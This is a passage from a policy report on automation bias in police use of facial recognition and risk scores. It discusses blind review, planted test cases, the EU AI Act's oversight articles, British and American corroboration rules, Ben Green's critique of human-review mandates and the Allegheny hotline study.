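Blind comparison applies the same principle to the second examiner, who doesn't know what the first one decided. Unlike an ordinary second check, it prevents a confident colleague from influencing the result. Both examiners can still make the same mistake when two faces look alike. The FBI introduced blind checks for some fingerprint comparisons after the Mayfield case, but under British procedure for face searches, an investigator still reviews a match that an operator has already approved.

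### Planting known errors

Reviewers who almost never see an error may stop expecting one. In a 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In 2007, Wolfe's team found that short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, reduced the misses.

Airport security uses a version of this idea. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has placed made-up cases among its examiners' normal work since 2015. Axon's planted errors in report drafts have the same purpose, but an obviously absurd sentence only tests whether the officer has read the draft. A plausible invention, like the refusal of medical care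 described earlier, would be a much better test.

Planted errors also give a force a known right answer, which real cases rarely provide. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the force can roughly estimate how many real ones they miss. The force must prepare believable cases and make certain that none of them leads to a real arrest or stays in a signed report. Staff may resent the tests if managers discipline them for every mistake.

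### A redesigned face search

The following procedure is a proposal based on this evidence, and no police force appears to have tested it as a whole. It is meant for searching stored photographs after a crime, and the times are assumptions for a routine case.

| Step | Error it could catch | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Before searching, the operator rates the image and notes the visible features of the face | A picture too poor to use, or features the operator sees only after looking at a candidate | 3 minutes per search |
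| The program shuffles the candidates and hides the scores until the operator has chosen one or none | A preference for the face ranked first | 2 minutes per search |
| A second examiner compares the same faces without knowing the first decision | A mistake by one examiner | 8 minutes per list |
| The investigator looks for evidence other than the face that links the person to the crime, and tests one reason the match could be wrong | A real lookalike, or an alibi that nobody checked | 60 minutes per person |
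| The force plants searches with known answers among the real ones | Reviewers who have stopped looking carefully | 15 minutes per planted search |

The second examiner should also receive some lists from which the operator chose nobody. Otherwise, the examiner would know from receiving a list that a colleague had found a match. Only some planted searches should contain the right person, so that reviewers can't pass by giving the same answer every time.

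Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches. The first two steps add 5,000 minutes. If operators choose a face in 200 searches, and the second examiner also receives 50 lists from which the operator chose no one, the blind comparisons take 2,000 minutes. If the operator and second examiner agree on 150 people, looking for other evidence takes 9,000 minutes. Twenty planted searches add 300 minutes. The total is 16,300 minutes, or about 16 minutes per search.

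More than half of the time the new steps take is spent on corroboration, which investigators are already supposed to seek. The other steps take about 7 minutes per search. At 25,000 searches a month, British forces would together need roughly 22 more full-time staff for those other steps, if each person worked 140 hours a month.

Corroboration is the most important step for a force to keep. A second examiner might well have agreed with the detective about Angela Lipps, but a search for other evidence would have found nothing placing her in North Dakota. The corroboration rule would also protect an innocent man who spent the evening at home alone, because police would have to find other evidence against him and he would not have to prove where he was. A witness picking his face from a line-up would not count as corroboration.

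In urgent cases, such as a search for someone who is threatening to kill, officers could use the first operator's match to find and speak to the person while the second examiner is still checking it. The message giving them the match should state that it is unconfirmed.

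## Legal duties of human review

A police force could adopt blind comparisons or planted searches without a change in the law. Legislators have mostly required a simpler safeguard, human review of the machine's output before anyone acts on it. This duty addresses automation bias only if the reviewer must look for evidence that the machine did not supply. European and British rules mostly concern who reviews the output, while several American rules concern what other evidence police need.

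### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name and applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For police, these include facial recognition searches and programs that estimate a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. The high-risk category does not clearly cover software that forecasts where crime will occur or software that drafts reports.

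Most of Article 14 concerns how a company designs its product. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the police force to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

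Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Article 14 also doesn't require the reviewer to look at anything besides the output. An officer could take a course on the bias, glance at a match for five seconds and approve it without clearly violating the article's wording.

The power to disregard an output matters more where officers do not already have it. Spanish officers, for example, cannot lower a VioGén risk level. If the program counts as AI under the Act, Spain may have to justify that restriction. The Act requires only oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", so Spain could argue that the restriction is acceptable because it protects women. The power to disregard an output helps only officers who have already noticed a reason to disagree with it.

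Article 14 sets a stricter rule for facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, under which nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" could mean that the second person must not know the first one's answer, but the Act does not state this explicitly, and its introductory notes allow the system's operator to be one of the two. Experiments with pairs of reviewers suggest that the second check may add little if that person can see that a colleague has approved the match.

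The two-person rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate. Mistakes by these users are the most likely to lead to someone being detained. An exception for urgent cases would have covered the sensible reasons for flexibility, such as a search for a kidnapped child when only one trained examiner is on duty. The campaign group Statewatch calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

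Even when police use the exception, Article 26 bars them from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a stored-image search. This comes closer to requiring corroboration, although an officer might argue that their own comparison of the two photographs already goes beyond the output.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including those in policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

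### Britain's proposed law and the regulator's audits

British law has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act for police. Data protection law restricts significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", but an officer nearly always makes the decision to stop or arrest someone, so the restriction rarely affects the tools discussed here.

The government set out its plans for a specific law in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November after a public consultation. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight posts, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to the Home Office, police use of facial recognition would have to be "intelligence led and proportionate", and the technology would need independent testing for bias. In extreme cases, the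 body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology.

These powers are useful, especially because officials kept the test results on the national face-search software from the public for more than a year. But they mostly concern when police may use a tool and how accurate it is. The announcement did not set out what an officer must do before acting on a match. These requirements may come later in a legal code of practice, which the government plans to write in consultation with the watchdog.

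A corroboration rule that appears only in a code of practice could be hard to enforce. In its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO pointed out that such codes are not usually directly enforceable. Oversight bodies instead enforce the legislation behind them. The ICO also warned that a new regulator might contradict existing ones.

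William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would go into the legislation and which into the code. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

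The new law could also fail to cover some tools. JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform charity, asked for a law that covers any policing tool used to classify, profile or draw inferences about people. A law limited to biometrics and similar technologies might leave a risk score or a software-written report with no review duty.

The ICO's audits of five police forces give some idea of how existing rules work. In its August 2026 report, the ICO called for clearer senior oversight and better training, and said forces should make sure staff understand their roles when using facial recognition. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations, about 21 per force, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Emily Keaney, the deputy commissioner, as saying that "significant improvements are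 still needed".

Confusion about roles could easily lead to over-reliance. If an operator thinks the investigator will test the match, and the investigator thinks the operator already has, nobody tests it. Bot Mutiny quotes the police inspectorate's finding that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, which suggests that this risk is real.

The audits are much less informative about whether reviewers catch mistakes. In 2025 the ICO praised South Wales and Gwent police for having trained staff oversee the technology so that no decision was "solely automated". According to Biometric Update, the audit covered areas such as training, data retention and impact assessments rather than the technology itself. Such an audit can confirm that a trained person reviewed each match even if that person approved every wrong one.

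The same problem affects court rulings on written policies. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court found the force's policy compatible with human rights law, but a policy that is lawful as written can still depend on operators who rarely reject an alert.

### American rules on corroboration

Some American rules deal with the evidence directly. The table compares two state laws with the 2024 settlement between Detroit and Robert Williams, whom the city's police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a facial recognition search.

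| Rule | What police may not do | What can count as corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State, 2020 law | Use a match as the sole basis for probable cause | Other information and evidence that police obtained lawfully |
| Maryland, 2024 law | Establish probable cause or a positive identification from a match alone | Additional evidence that police obtained independently |
| Detroit, 2024 settlement | Arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match and a line-up that followed directly from it | Independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime |

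The differences in wording matter in a case like Williams's. Besides the match, Detroit police had a contractor who picked Williams out of a line-up after seeing only the shop's video. Under Washington's wording, that choice could count as other evidence, and the arrest might have been lawful. In Maryland, a court would have to decide whether a line-up is "independently obtained" when police held it only because of the match. Detroit's settlement avoids that question, because police there may not hold a line-up until they have independent and reliable evidence against the person.

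Detroit's rule would also have helped Dillon, the Florida man whom witnesses picked after a face search, because police would have needed evidence such as a phone record or a car registration before showing his photograph to anyone. Of the three rules, Detroit's best fits the research on how a face search contaminates a line-up.

If police must have evidence beyond a facial recognition match, they may be unable to pursue a correct match when the culprit left no other trace. For example, a detective might have only a clear video and a witness who saw the robber's face. The witness can still describe the robber before seeing any photographs, and details such as height or a tattoo can then support the match or count against it.

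The settlement also required Detroit to train its officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used face searches to obtain arrest warrants. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, until 2028. After that, the rules will remain in place only if the city keeps them voluntarily.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that duties of human review can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

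His first objection is that reviewers can't do what these policies expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because any official who clicks "approve" makes the decision partly human. Giving reviewers discretion doesn't solve the problem, since people often follow bad advice and override good advice. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants. He also considers explanations and training inadequate.

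Governments often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong. Green points out that judging the algorithm's predictions can be harder than making them.

His second objection is that a review requirement makes a flawed tool look safe. After Williams's arrest, the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and Detroit's police chief told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give detectives that system. The promise of a human decision can also reassure people in Britain. In the Home Office announcement, a former head of counter-terrorism policing cites "a real police officer making the final decision" as one reason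 for confidence in live facial recognition.

Green finds a similar problem in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld the defendant's sentence partly because he would have received it without the score. A court has reason to use a score only if the score is allowed to change some sentences, and then it relies on judges to notice when the score is wrong.

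The argument about blame is persuasive, but the argument about ability is too broad for some police work. Much of the evidence for it concerns people judging a prediction with little other information. Corroboration is a different task, because a detective can discover that a suspect's phone was 12 miles from the crime scene without understanding the algorithm.

Green also writes that none of these policies defines meaningful oversight, but Washington's law defines "meaningful human review" as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. Someone could meet that definition without checking anything, which supports Green's wider point.

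He would replace blanket review rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then decide whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. Once the algorithm was in use, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

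This would have forced police chiefs to produce evidence that operators can correct candidate lists before forces came to depend on them. It would also delay tools that work, and a laboratory test may not predict how officers behave after two years of use. Some of Green's objections do not depend on accuracy. He thinks governments should ban police facial recognition even if reviewers could catch every error, because it expands surveillance, and experiments on automation bias cannot settle whether that justifies a ban.

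### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence against general pessimism about human reviewers comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, a program began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. If the score was above a certain level, the program marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

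For some time, the program miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

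Workers were less likely to override high scores. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake, so they overrode the wrong labels only somewhat more often than mandatory labels overall. Not all of the investigations in this second group were mistakes, because a case just below the mandatory level could still deserve a visit.

Before they had the program, the workers investigated 58% of the cases that it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they were not simply ignoring it. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence, which is roughly what a review duty is supposed to achieve.

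De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons this worked. Workers had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information when the program had misread it. They had also learned to screen calls before the scores were introduced. The study used past decisions and could not test either explanation. It also measured errors against the score the program should have shown, so it doesn't show whether workers would notice a correctly calculated score that was wrong about a family.

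Police use of risk scores can come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A Spanish officer using VioGén has interviewed the woman and can read her file, although an officer who joined after the system was introduced may never have rated a case without it. Face searches are much further from meeting them, because the operator has no second set of records that would show a mistake. An officer responding to a live alert has even less information.

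How readily people defer to a tool may also depend on the kind of question it answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions about the future. Face matching is closer to diagnosis, while risk scoring is a form of prediction. The hotline result therefore supports giving officers more freedom to overrule risk scores, but it is much weaker evidence that a detective would reject a mistaken face match.

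### Records that would make the duty checkable

Someone outside the force can enforce a review duty only if the review leaves a record. Four kinds of record would help, though each can mislead an inspector who reads it in isolation.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The review: who did it, what they saw and what other evidence they checked | Reviews by untrained staff, or matches with no corroboration | Whether the reviewer paid attention |
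| The override: the output, the decision and the reason | Reviewers who never disagree, or who disagree more often for one ethnic group | Whether the overrides were correct |
| The time spent | Reviews too short to be real | Whether a long review was careful |
| The outcome: what police did to the person and whether the output proved right | Errors that reviewers let through | Errors that nobody ever discovered |

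Article 12 of the AI Act will require remote biometric identification systems to be able to log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which images led to a match and who verified the result. Those logs could show that a reviewer approved a list of 20 faces in ten seconds. They don't have to include the reviewer's reasons, any other evidence or what happened to the person identified.

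A law should not set a target for overrides. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with a machine as a sign that its decisions are really automated, which is reasonable as a warning but would be a poor rule. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. One rejects 40 wrong outputs and 10 correct ones, and the other rejects 5 wrong outputs and 45 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first has let 10 errors through and the second 45. Detecting that difference would require checking outcomes or planting known errors among the outputs.

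A minimum review time would be just as easy to satisfy, because an officer can leave the screen open without reading it. Review times are more useful for choosing which cases an inspector should read in full.

Outcome records need to cover everyone the tool affected. Academic auditors quoted in ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* found that the Metropolitan Police had not recorded the demographic breakdown of the stops, searches and arrests that followed live facial recognition. Without that information, nobody could tell whether officers' decisions had reduced or worsened the effect of any bias in the software.

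The inspector also needs access that does not depend on the force's consent. The ICO's *West Yorkshire Police* (2026) describes an audit that the force had agreed to, but a force with poor records has the most reason to refuse. Webster has asked for the new British watchdog to have powers of audit and inspection. These should include the power to choose cases at random instead of accepting the force's selection.

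Finally, a missing record must have consequences. A judge could refuse to consider a match in an arrest warrant application unless the file names the other evidence and explains how police found it. The detective would then have to look for that evidence before the arrest, when it can still keep an innocent person out of jail.
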